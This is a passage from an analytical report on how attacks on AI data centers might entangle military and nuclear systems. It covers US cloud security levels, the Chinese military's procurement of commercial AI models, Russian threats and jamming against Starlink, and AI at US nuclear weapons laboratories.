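| 5 | Unclassified data that needs more protection, including national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors | US citizens, nationals or "US persons" |
| 6 | Classified, up to secret | Federal agencies and contractors on secret networks | US citizens |

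Most JWCC work is at levels 5 and 6, according to AFCEA. The contract also covers top secret work, to which other rules apply.

Some levels require only logical separation, in which customers share a physical machine and software divides it into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. Encryption adds another barrier, and DISA wants the Pentagon to hold the keys. The main danger is that a flaw in the dividing software could give one customer access to another's data. Physical separation avoids this by running the Pentagon's work on servers, storage and networks that outside customers never use.

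DISA accepts logical separation at levels 2 and 4. At level 6, it requires dedicated equipment in facilities the government has approved for classified work, and it allows only private connections to secret networks. The rules for level 5 are less clear. One passage of the guide allows logical separation from outside customers, but a later passage, which DISA noted it was reviewing, requires physical separation from everyone except federal agencies. Even at level 6, different federal users can share a machine, so a secret supply database and a secret planning tool could run on the same server and be destroyed by the same fire.

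Amazon has gone beyond separate machines and built whole cloud regions for the government. It opened the first, GovCloud, in 2011 for sensitive but unclassified work. In 2014 it opened a top secret region, which Amazon describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud (one with no connection to the public internet) the government had accredited for classified work. It added a secret region in 2017, and between 2018 and 2025 it opened a second region of each kind.

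### What the separation leaves shared

These arrangements protect against spies and leaks, but much less against missiles. DISA's separation rules cover servers, storage, the network that links them, and the systems the provider uses to manage them. The rules cover the building only at level 6. Below that level, a company can put military and civilian machines in adjacent rooms or in the same room. DISA treats some equipment in commercial data centers as if it were on a military base, provided it is in a protected space such as a locked room, a cage, or at minimum a locked cabinet.

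Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of strikes in the Gulf in 2026, observes that a physical attack that damages one server will probably affect others in the same building, particularly if it starts a fire. DISA's definition leaves out power and cooling, so two services that satisfy the separation rules could still depend on the same substation.

People and software can also link the two kinds of work. Staff must meet citizenship and background-check requirements, but these rules do not by themselves stop a vetted engineer from working on commercial services too. DISA expects a level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial one, which saves the Pentagon from paying for a separate design but means that both are likely to have the same flaws. If saboteurs hid code in the commercial software to spoil a training run, it might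 reach the classified copy in an ordinary update, even though no cable connects the two.

Under a defense purchasing rule, *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, providers must keep government data in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or American territories, unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official has authorized another place. DISA says the rule is meant to stop foreigners and foreign governments from seizing or misusing the data. As a side effect, a rival who wanted to destroy the main stores of American defense data would have to attack American territory, which any president would treat as very serious whatever the target was used for.

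The rule allows exceptions, and outsiders may not hear of them. After Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, Just Security wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had authorized anyone to keep data there. It said any military use was more likely to involve running AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, than storing data.

### Amazon's plan for government AI

On November 24, 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the American government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). It plans to start construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to its GovCloud, secret and top secret regions, more than is operating at New Carlisle, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking. The plan makes it harder to argue that classified clouds are too small to matter to the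 AI race.

Amazon gave one total for all three kinds of region, so most of the capacity could be unclassified. Civilian agencies will also use it, and Amazon's examples include drug discovery and energy research as well as analyzing satellite images to detect threats. Amazon plans to spend "up to $50 billion", which doesn't commit it to any particular amount.

Still, the plan would bring classified work and AI compute closer together than the earlier contracts did. Amazon listed Nvidia's AI hardware, its own Trainium chips, a service for training and adapting models, and frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude. Agencies could train models in these regions as well as use them. A rival adding up American AI compute might well include this capacity, and attacking it would mean attacking government data centers, some of them secret or top secret.

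It would also be difficult to tell such a site from a commercial training campus. Analysts can estimate a data center's size from the cooling equipment and power lines visible in satellite photographs, but they cannot determine from those photographs whether the chips are being used to train a company's next model or to search for missile launchers.

### An Israeli unit on Microsoft's cloud

Other countries sometimes store their military data abroad. According to Just Security, Unit 8200 of the Israeli military reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intelligence, including recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and to run an OpenAI language model. Israel also used Amazon's cloud, whose AI tools were more capable than the government's own.

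In the fall of 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access. A military that relies on a commercial cloud can lose it without being attacked, because the company that owns the machines can withdraw the service. Storing military data abroad also makes it harder to keep a strike limited. An enemy of Israel that wanted to destroy those recordings would have had to bomb the Netherlands, a NATO member, and a country that bombed a Dutch data center for some other reason could have destroyed Israeli intelligence files without knowing they were there.

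### What outsiders can tell, and the nuclear question

Outsiders can learn a good deal about these arrangements in general. Contract notices list the companies, spending ceilings and classification levels. DISA keeps a catalog of the cloud services it has authorized, and Amazon's region names show roughly which side of the country each region is on.

DISA authorizes cloud services rather than individual data centers, so its catalog doesn't show which buildings the services use. A provider must tell the agency that hires it where the agency's data could be at any time, but not which of those locations actually hold it. Cloud software copies and moves data between machines, which DISA says can make its physical location "difficult or impossible to ascertain". Foreign intelligence services may know more than the public does, through spies or intercepted messages. They may also be wrong, and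 a government would struggle to correct them if it couldn't easily establish where its own data was.

A Georgia Tech article on Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf noted that when American service members use Claude, the computing usually takes place on a secure Amazon cloud. But it was still unclear whether those data centers had done any work for the American military.

None of these contract notices, rules and company statements describes a nuclear command function running in a commercial cloud. This is only weak evidence that none does, because the documents list classification levels and types of service but rarely name missions. A nuclear planning tool could be part of the top secret work without being mentioned in any of them.

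A better reason for doubt is that nuclear command has to keep working during an attack, while the impact levels in DISA's guide set standards for confidentiality (keeping data secret) and integrity (preventing tampering). For availability, DISA checks providers only against the ordinary federal baseline and leaves anything stricter to the individual contract. Level 6 authorization therefore doesn't prove that a service would survive a war. Where a failure would be especially serious, DISA tells offices to write extra requirements into the contract or use the Pentagon's own data centers. The people who run nuclear command would have good reason to use the Pentagon's data centers, although the guide doesn't require it.

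There is more evidence for an indirect connection, through intelligence. Intelligence analysts help leaders judge whether a reported attack makes political sense, and their agencies have used Amazon's cloud since 2014. If a strike on data centers disabled the analysts' tools, leaders might have to interpret an ambiguous warning with less help, even if every satellite, radar and transmitter still worked. The loss would probably be partial, because Amazon now has two top secret regions and the CIA's later contract added other suppliers. How quickly the analysts could resume work at another site is not public.

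## 2017 to 2026: the Chinese military's access to commercial AI

Outsiders know less about who provides computing to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), than about the Pentagon's cloud suppliers. The Chinese government has a declared policy of using private technology for military purposes. Procurement records show that the PLA buys AI from many private firms and wants to use commercial models, but not that every large Chinese AI company works for it, which would make an attack on almost any Chinese data center an attack on the armed forces. Hardly any of the evidence concerns a particular data center.

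### Military-civil fusion and the law

China calls the policy military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made the policy central to his defense program. Xi wants technology to move from civilian companies and universities to the armed forces, and he wants private firms to compete with the inefficient state companies that have long dominated the defense industry. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their aims have not changed.

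Fusion works mostly through incentives such as contracts and subsidies, but two laws let the state compel help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret, so the security services could demand a cloud company's customer data in peacetime. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition civilian equipment and buildings once the state has ordered a mobilization. They could use it to take over a data center that had never done military work and use it for that purpose in the first week of a war.

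The duty to help when asked is not evidence that anyone has asked for help. The policy has also had mixed success. McFaul and colleagues found that private firms still face high barriers to entering the defense market and that the government still shields state companies from competition, especially for major weapons.

### What the contract notices show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample of the models' work by hand. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. They focused on the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

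| Type of supplier | Organizations | Known value of contracts | Share of known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of these organizations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But they received only about a quarter of the contract value disclosed in the notices. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state companies or research institutions with defense ties. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. Even its independence is debatable, since it used to be a subsidiary of the speech-recognition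 company iFlytek and its later owners included iFlytek executives.

Sichuan Tengden, a private company founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The Rocket Force has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. It also has conventional missiles, so the sale does not show that a private company has any part in nuclear operations.

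The 2,090 notices that gave a value came to $535.5 million over two years, a small sum compared with China's reported military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Amazon plans to spend nearly a hundred times as much as that sum on computing for the American government. The PLA's total spending on AI could be higher, because the study covers only public notices and not classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues also warn that their notices may not be typical of what the PLA buys.

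The study's broad definition of "AI-related" is the bigger difficulty for anyone interested in data centers. It includes drones, virtual reality, logistics systems and robots as well as language models, so a company could win several of these contracts without ever running a military program on its own servers. The notices are good evidence that the PLA has many private AI suppliers, but they provide little information about where it does its computing.

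*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, covering command, communications, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted tools to improve sensors, combine data from several sources and help commanders make decisions. Such tools could serve nuclear as well as conventional command, but the requests do not show that the PLA has used them for either.

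### Tenders for DeepSeek, Qwen and Huawei chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a model that it said rivaled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The PLA soon began requesting DeepSeek models by name. A Reuters investigation that fall, carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, led in supplying the PLA with DeepSeek tools, and that some pilot projects were under way.

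By 2026 the PLA was naming a wider range of models in its purchasing notices. In April two US House committees opened an inquiry into the security risks of Chinese AI models. Their November report cited several of these notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, which staff could adapt | GLM, from the company Zhipu |
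| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on an internal network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10, 2026 | A cyber range, where personnel practice attacking computer systems | DeepSeek |

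The January notice matters most for the entanglement argument because it concerns a command system, though it doesn't specify nuclear command and the servers were for development work. The medical notice is a useful contrast because an army can use the same model to command troops and to fill in hospital forms.

All these documents record what the PLA wanted to buy. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. According to TechCentral, which carried the Reuters investigation, Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products it found in tenders and patents.

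Reuters also found in the records that PLA-affiliated organizations wanted and used AI chips made by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analyzed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters could not confirm this. The PLA was also still looking for chips from the American company Nvidia, including types that the United States bars China from buying.

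Even someone who could inspect the chips in a Chinese data center could not tell from their brand whether it served the military or commercial customers. The tenders suggest that the PLA uses both Huawei and Nvidia chips, and Nvidia said in 2025 that competitors such as Huawei were now supplying China's commercial data centers.

### Using a model without using its maker's data center

DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run it on their own machines. The developer may never know who is using it. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customized Qwen models on computers in the United States and had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. Its use of Qwen therefore doesn't imply that it depends on Alibaba's data centers in China.

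The same reasoning applies to the PLA. Its May 2026 request required all four model families to work entirely inside a military network. A copy installed there would survive an attack on DeepSeek's buildings. The PLA would lose later versions of the model and perhaps technical help from its makers, but this would not affect a general trying to follow a battle that night.

For these uses, the PLA probably depends only weakly on commercial data centers. It depends much more on its own servers, which are presumably on military premises. An attacker who wanted only to slow Chinese AI would have little reason to hit those servers, because they contribute almost nothing to training the next frontier model.

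If a developer doesn't release a model's weights, however, the PLA would need the developer to install a copy on a military network or provide access to its own servers. The PLA may also rent chips from a cloud company when it needs more than it owns, for instance to train a large model on secret data. Such arrangements would create the kind of dependence required for the entanglement argument to hold, and they would be much harder to find in public tenders than a request for servers.

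### The allegations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

American officials have accused both companies of doing far more to help the PLA than publishing a model. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related organizations, had supplied technology services to PLA research institutions, and was sharing user information with the state's surveillance system (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not verify the procurement figures, and DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips.

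Journalists and researchers have since found tenders that make the 150 mentions plausible. The mentions are weaker evidence that DeepSeek gave willing support, because a buyer can write "DeepSeek" in a tender without asking the company, and another company can install the model. Services to research institutions would be stronger evidence, but the official gave Reuters no public evidence for that claim.

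The official also said that DeepSeek was trying to gain remote use of American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. If so, part of China's AI program could be running in a third country, much as Israel's intelligence files were stored in the Netherlands.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba supported Chinese military operations against American targets and gave Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including internet addresses and payment records. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and an Alibaba spokesperson called them "completely false", according to TRT World. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo did not specify the alleged targets.

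In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which are barred from American defense contracts. The list had grown from roughly 130 entries to 188, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026). The published reasons are much milder than the memo. Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) says Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages state-owned companies and affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which runs industrial policy. Alibaba's entry does not mention the PLA. The entry for Tencent, another large internet company, cites an indirect affiliation with the PLA but does not explain it.

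Alibaba sued the US Defense Department, saying it had no relationship with the commission and held no military license, and that the ministry regulates every company operating in China, including American ones. "A regulator is not an affiliate," Alibaba argued in its petition (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). On the published reasons alone, this is a strong reply. In October a judge ruled for Alibaba on a side issue, whether the government could deny Pentagon contracts to companies that share a lobbying firm with Alibaba (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

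The public can learn little from either the accusations or the denials. The law requires the Pentagon to publish only the unclassified part of its list, and American agencies may have intelligence that they won't reveal. A Chinese company could not lawfully admit to receiving a secret request for help, so it would issue the same denial whether or not it had received one.

Diplomacy also affects who appears on American blacklists. The US government considered restricting DeepSeek's access to American technology in 2026, but the White House held back before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian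 agencies that fall, and that China objected. We can't tell from either step whether any of the computers DeepSeek uses do military work.

The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They inferred with "moderate confidence" that the unit had some line of contact with Zhipu, but did not report what the visitors talked about. The visits are better evidence of a relationship than a tender that names a model, but they were to an office, and Zhipu's chips may be hundreds of kilometers away.

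### The state computing hubs

The Chinese government also plans where data centers go. In 2022 it launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, under which it designated eight national computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. The program aims to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper. Some of the hubs are in the east, near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, for work that cannot tolerate the delay of sending data across the country.

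A hub is a region with many buildings and many owners, so the state's role in planning it is no evidence of military use. Co-location is still possible, since neighbors in a cluster may share power lines and cables.

The procurement evidence does not show whether the PLA uses commercial data centers. McFaul and colleagues recorded where suppliers have their headquarters, which can be far from their servers. The notices in the House report, as IANS describes them, name models and tasks but no commercial data center.

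Location can easily mislead as evidence of which computing facilities the military uses. Emerging Technology Observatory describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range. One of the ten clusters is also in Anhui, at Wuhu, but that is no evidence that the range uses it. Sichuan, which shares a hub with the city of Chongqing, is home to organizations involved in developing nuclear weapons, according to McFaul and colleagues. But the province is larger than Germany, so their presence there is also a poor guide to any one building.

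### What an American planner could know about one site

To judge whether a data center in one of these hubs does work that China's strategic forces need, an American planner would need information about the building, but almost all of the evidence would be about the company. Satellite photographs would show the building's size and cooling equipment. Company announcements might identify the owner and perhaps the main tenant. Tenders would show whether the PLA had asked for that company's models, and the Pentagon's list would show whether Washington considers it a military company.

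The planner may wrongly conclude that the site serves the armed forces, a false positive, for several reasons. The PLA may run the owner's open-weight model on its own machines. The owner may have sold the PLA drones or translation software, or the tender may never have led to a working product. A large cloud company also has many buildings, and one military contract can make all of them suspect.

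False negatives, in which the planner overlooks real military work, have different causes. Classified contracts do not appear in public notices, and a reseller with an unfamiliar name may rent the chips. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to non-public ones, so the public record may end just as the relationship becomes important. An answer that is correct in peacetime could also become wrong after a mobilization order.

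Suppose, using made-up numbers, that China has 100 large AI sites and 10 of them do work that its strategic forces need. A planner flags any site whose owner appears in PLA tenders or on the Pentagon's list. This catches 7 of the 10 sites and misses 3, and it also wrongly flags 36 of the 90 harmless sites.

| | Does strategic work | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 54 | 57 |

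Only 7 of the 43 flagged sites, or about one in six, do strategic work. Among the 57 unflagged sites, 3 do, or about 5 percent, so attacking one of them looks fairly safe. But slowing a national AI program would probably take more than one strike, and if the planner chose three unflagged sites at random, the chance that at least one did strategic work would be about 15 percent.

American intelligence agencies may do much better than this, with intercepted messages or a source inside the company. They would need such intelligence about each building and have to keep it up to date, because a cloud company can move a customer's work to another site without any visible change to the buildings.

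Even a planner who was right about the building would have to consider how Chinese leaders would interpret the attack. The Pentagon has publicly listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company. If the United States then destroyed an Alibaba training campus and said it had only wanted to slow AI research, officials in Beijing could cite that list as a reason to doubt the explanation.

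## 2022: Russia's threats against commercial satellites used by Ukraine

Russia has faced a choice much like the American planner's, but in a real war. Since 2022, Ukraine's forces have communicated through satellites that belong to American companies and also serve the public. Russia hacked one company's network, jammed another's, and told the United Nations that such satellites could become targets. No one has publicly reported a physical Russian attack on any of them.

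### The Viasat hack

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite that the American company Viasat uses to sell internet access across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two overlapping attacks. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. An intruder also used a badly configured VPN appliance, a device for connecting to a private network from outside, to reach the system that engineers use to manage customers' modems. The intruder then sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, which overwrote data in their memory and knocked tens of thousands of them off the network.

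Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had interfered with the satellite itself. A factory reset could repair the modems, but the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

American and European officials think the attackers wanted to make it harder for Ukraine's government and military to communicate, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, lists the military among the users in Ukraine whose modems failed. Viasat said the attack had not affected the government customers it managed itself, so the military users were presumably on the consumer service, which a contractor ran. If so, some of Ukraine's military communications depended on a service sold mainly to households, and the network's separate arrangements for governments did not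 protect them.

Viasat said that several thousand customers lost service in Ukraine and tens of thousands in the rest of Europe. The German company Enercon told The Stack that it could no longer monitor or control 5,800 wind turbines remotely. Russia had no obvious reason to disrupt a company in Germany, which is a NATO member.

Western governments were slow to condemn the attack. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) blamed the Russian military on May 10, 75 days after the attack. An EU declaration, which Norway's foreign ministry (Utenriksdepartementet) reproduced in *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), said the hack came an hour before the invasion and had helped it. Intelligence agencies may have known who was responsible much sooner, but the delay is a bad sign for a crisis in which leaders have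 a few hours to work out who sabotaged a data center and why.

### Starlink becomes part of the weapons

Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, uses thousands of small satellites in low orbits. A terminal on the ground switches from one satellite to the next as they pass overhead. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine after Russia attacked the country's infrastructure, according to Tingley (2022), in *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime*. The companies Planet, Maxar and BlackSky photographed the fighting from orbit and published the pictures.

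By 2026 SpaceX's satellites were helping to guide weapons. Ukrainian forces mostly used Starlink for communications and data, but for drone attacks they used Starshield, a more heavily encrypted service that SpaceX designed for governments, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Ukrainian pilots used Starshield to crash interceptors into Russian attack drones and to hit munitions depots and command centers up to 125 miles from the front. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) reported that one Ukrainian corps put Starlink on its mid-range strike drones, which extended their range to as much as 150 miles.

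### The warnings at the United Nations

Russia's public warnings began on September 12, 2022, when the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov addressed a UN working group on space threats in Geneva. He said that the way the United States and its allies were using civilian satellites amounted to "indirect involvement in military conflicts". He added that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation."

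Vorontsov read out a similar statement in New York on October 4, this time on behalf of his superior, Vladimir Yermakov, according to *US uses space infrastructure for military purposes in Ukrainian context* from TASS, the Russian state news agency. On October 26 he repeated the warning to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to TASS's *US satellites may be legitimate targets if used in conflict in Ukraine*. He did not name a company, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022).

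White House spokesman John Kirby answered the next day that the United States would respond to any attack on its infrastructure. He did not say how, or whether jamming would count as an attack. Vorontsov had also not said how much help to Ukraine would make a satellite a target, or whether Russia would use a missile, a jammer or a hacker. This vagueness let both governments sound firm without committing themselves, but neither could be sure of the other's limits.

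TASS reported that Yermakov repeated the "legitimate target" warning in 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) makes almost the same complaint about commercial satellites but omits the warning. The omission could reflect a change of policy or just a difference in drafting.

In October 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made a more colorful threat over Rassvet, a satellite network that Russia is building as its equivalent of Starlink. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had told the *Financial Times* that he had repeatedly asked President Trump to impose sanctions on the companies developing it. Medvedev said that "blocking" Rassvet at Kyiv's request could only mean destroying it, and that this would lead to a full-scale space war in which Starlink satellites would drop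 like ornaments off a dried-out Christmas tree, according to Латухина (2026), in *Медведев предостерег США от войны в космосе*, an article in the Russian government's newspaper. If he was answering Zelensky, he treated a request for sanctions as a plan for a physical attack. Ten days later the Kremlin only urged others not to use Starlink for military purposes, according to Коммерсантъ's *В Кремле призвали не использовать технологии Starlink в военных целях* (2026).

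If Russia wanted to drive the companies out of the war, its warnings failed. In 2026, Ukraine was using SpaceX's satellites for more lethal purposes than it had been when Vorontsov gave the first warning.

### Jamming, and weapons still in development

On the battlefield, Russia responded mainly by interfering with the satellites' signals. Alexey Leonkov, who edits a Russian military magazine, said that Russian forces began testing ways to disrupt Starlink almost as soon as Ukraine started relying on it (Blinova, 2026, *Why Russia's Growing EW Arsenal is Becoming a Serious Threat to Starlink*). He was speaking to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet that had every reason to make the effort sound impressive. *New Russian electronic warfare system aims directly at Starlink satellites* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a newer system, Volna Kupol Garant, which is supposed to overload the satellites'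 receiving antennas so that terminals over a wide area lose their connection. Jamming of this kind leaves the satellite intact, and service can return when the jammer is switched off.

In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspected Russia of developing a "zone-effect" weapon against Starlink (PBS, *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service*, 2025). The weapon would release hundreds of thousands of dense pellets into Starlink's orbits and could disable several satellites at once. Analysts who had not seen the intelligence were doubtful (Jamaica Gleaner, *Starlink in the crosshairs*, 2025). Some experts thought such a weapon would be more useful for frightening opponents than for fighting (Telangana Today, *Western intelligence suspects Russia is developing new weapon to target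 Musk's Starlink*). Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026), a legal analysis, connects the report with earlier ones that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in space.

The pellet weapon would create its own entanglement problem, because a cloud of pellets could hit satellites that work for the Pentagon along with those in the same orbits that help Ukraine. Starshield can carry classified government equipment as well as communications. American officials might see an attack that Russia meant only to weaken Ukraine as an attack on American forces, especially if the debris also threatened satellites that watch for missile launches.

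*Alerte pour Starlink* (Rahmoune, October 2026) described reports that Russian satellites had followed one belonging to ICEYE, a Finnish company that sells radar images. Following a satellite does not harm it, but could be practice for an attack.

### Why Russia has not destroyed a commercial satellite

Starlink's size is one likely reason Russia has left it alone. In November 2021 Russia used a missile to destroy one of its own satellites, so it can destroy a single one. But Starlink has more than 10,000 active satellites, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Security Council Calls for Rapid Deployment of Starlink Rival Satellites* (2026). At one missile each, Russia would need more than 100 missiles to remove 1 percent of them, and Ukrainian users might hardly notice. The reported pellet weapon fits this explanation, since with it Russia would not need a missile for every satellite.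 But Starlink's size does not explain why Russia also left Maxar alone, which had only a handful of imaging satellites in 2022.

Debris is another possible reason, because fragments in orbit would endanger Russian satellites too. This concern weighs more against a pellet cloud than against a single missile, since Russia was willing to create debris in 2021 just to test a weapon. Russia also has more to lose now than it did then, because it launched the first group of Rassvet satellites in March 2026 and had just over 30 in orbit by October.

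Fear of American retaliation would explain Russia's restraint toward both Starlink and Maxar. This explanation is difficult to test because a government that has been deterred has little reason to admit it. Comparison with the Finnish company ICEYE doesn't settle the question, because Finland joined NATO in 2023 and an attack on ICEYE's satellites could also draw an American response.

It is plausible that jamming gave Russia some of what it wanted at little risk, and that shooting down a few satellites would have achieved hardly anything more. There is only weak evidence that Russia found jamming sufficient. Ukrainian drones were still relying on SpaceX's satellites in November 2026. That month, experts on Russia's Security Council warned that Starlink could be used to destabilize countries around the world and called for Russia to build its own satellites faster, which suggests they did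 not think jamming had solved the problem.

These explanations are compatible and predict the same outcome, so the outcome is not evidence of which one mattered most. The futility of small attacks and the fear of retaliation together seem to explain it best, with the fear of retaliation mattering more in Maxar's case.

### From satellites to data centers

Russia's conduct is fairly good evidence that a nuclear power can repeatedly call a rival's commercial infrastructure a legitimate target for years without physically attacking it. Similar language about data centers therefore does not necessarily mean that missiles will follow. But the United States never had to respond to the destruction of a commercial satellite, so the episode provides no evidence about how a government would interpret or respond to a strike on its companies' data centers.

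Private ownership did little to reassure Russia, as Vorontsov's phrase "quasi-civilian" suggests. It also made it harder to tell who was in charge. In October 2026 Ukrainian troops found that Starshield no longer worked on drones flying faster than about 160 kilometers an hour, roughly half the previous speed of some of their most-used models. Musk said such decisions were up to the US government. Reuters' sources said the order had come from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Altman noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Musk gave the order. When Ukraine complained of new limits in November, SpaceX said that nothing had changed. If Ukraine can't establish who controls a network that its troops use every day, a rival government would struggle to establish who controls an AI company's data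 centers, and might assume that the state does.

Vorontsov threatened retaliation for help that the satellites were already giving to an army at war, and Iran's 2026 threat against technology companies also came during a war. But an attack meant to slow AI progress could come in peacetime, against a campus that had never helped any army. The Russian and Iranian threats are therefore weak evidence of how willing governments are to launch such an attack.

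Data centers are also much harder to replace than satellites. Starlink was probably safer because destroying a few satellites would have achieved little, but a training campus lacks that protection. If a company trained its models at five campuses of equal size, destroying one would remove a fifth of its capacity, probably for more than a year. To remove a fifth of Starlink, an attacker would have to destroy more than 2,000 satellites, and SpaceX can launch over twenty replacements on a single rocket.

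By contrast, a data center's location gives an attacker more reason to hesitate than a satellite's does. Russia could destroy a Starlink satellite without killing anyone or sending a weapon across a border, because the satellite has no crew and orbits outside any country's territory. A data center has staff and is inside a country. To destroy one in the United States or China from a distance, an attacker would have to send missiles or drones into a nuclear-armed country, whose leaders might detect them before knowing what the target was.

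## 2023 to 2026: AI at nuclear weapons laboratories and on federal land

The US government is offering companies land for data centers at nuclear sites and military bases, and the laboratories that design its warheads already run a commercial AI model on one of their own supercomputers. If current plans go ahead, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina will have an AI data center about as large as any operating today. The site also supplies tritium for warheads, so American officials who learned that missiles were approaching it would think first of nuclear weapons.

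### Supercomputers for warheads that nobody tests

The United States ended underground nuclear explosive tests in 1992. In 1995 it launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep warheads safe and reliable without such tests, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads. The NNSA's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, do most of the science.

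As warheads age, radioactive decay slowly damages their plutonium, and the explosives and plastics around it deteriorate. The laboratories take old warheads apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and compare the results with data from nuclear tests before 1992. They use computer models to estimate whether the aged parts would still work. These models need enormous computing power because they must simulate explosives squeezing plutonium within millionths of a second, and a small crack or gap on one side can spoil the result.

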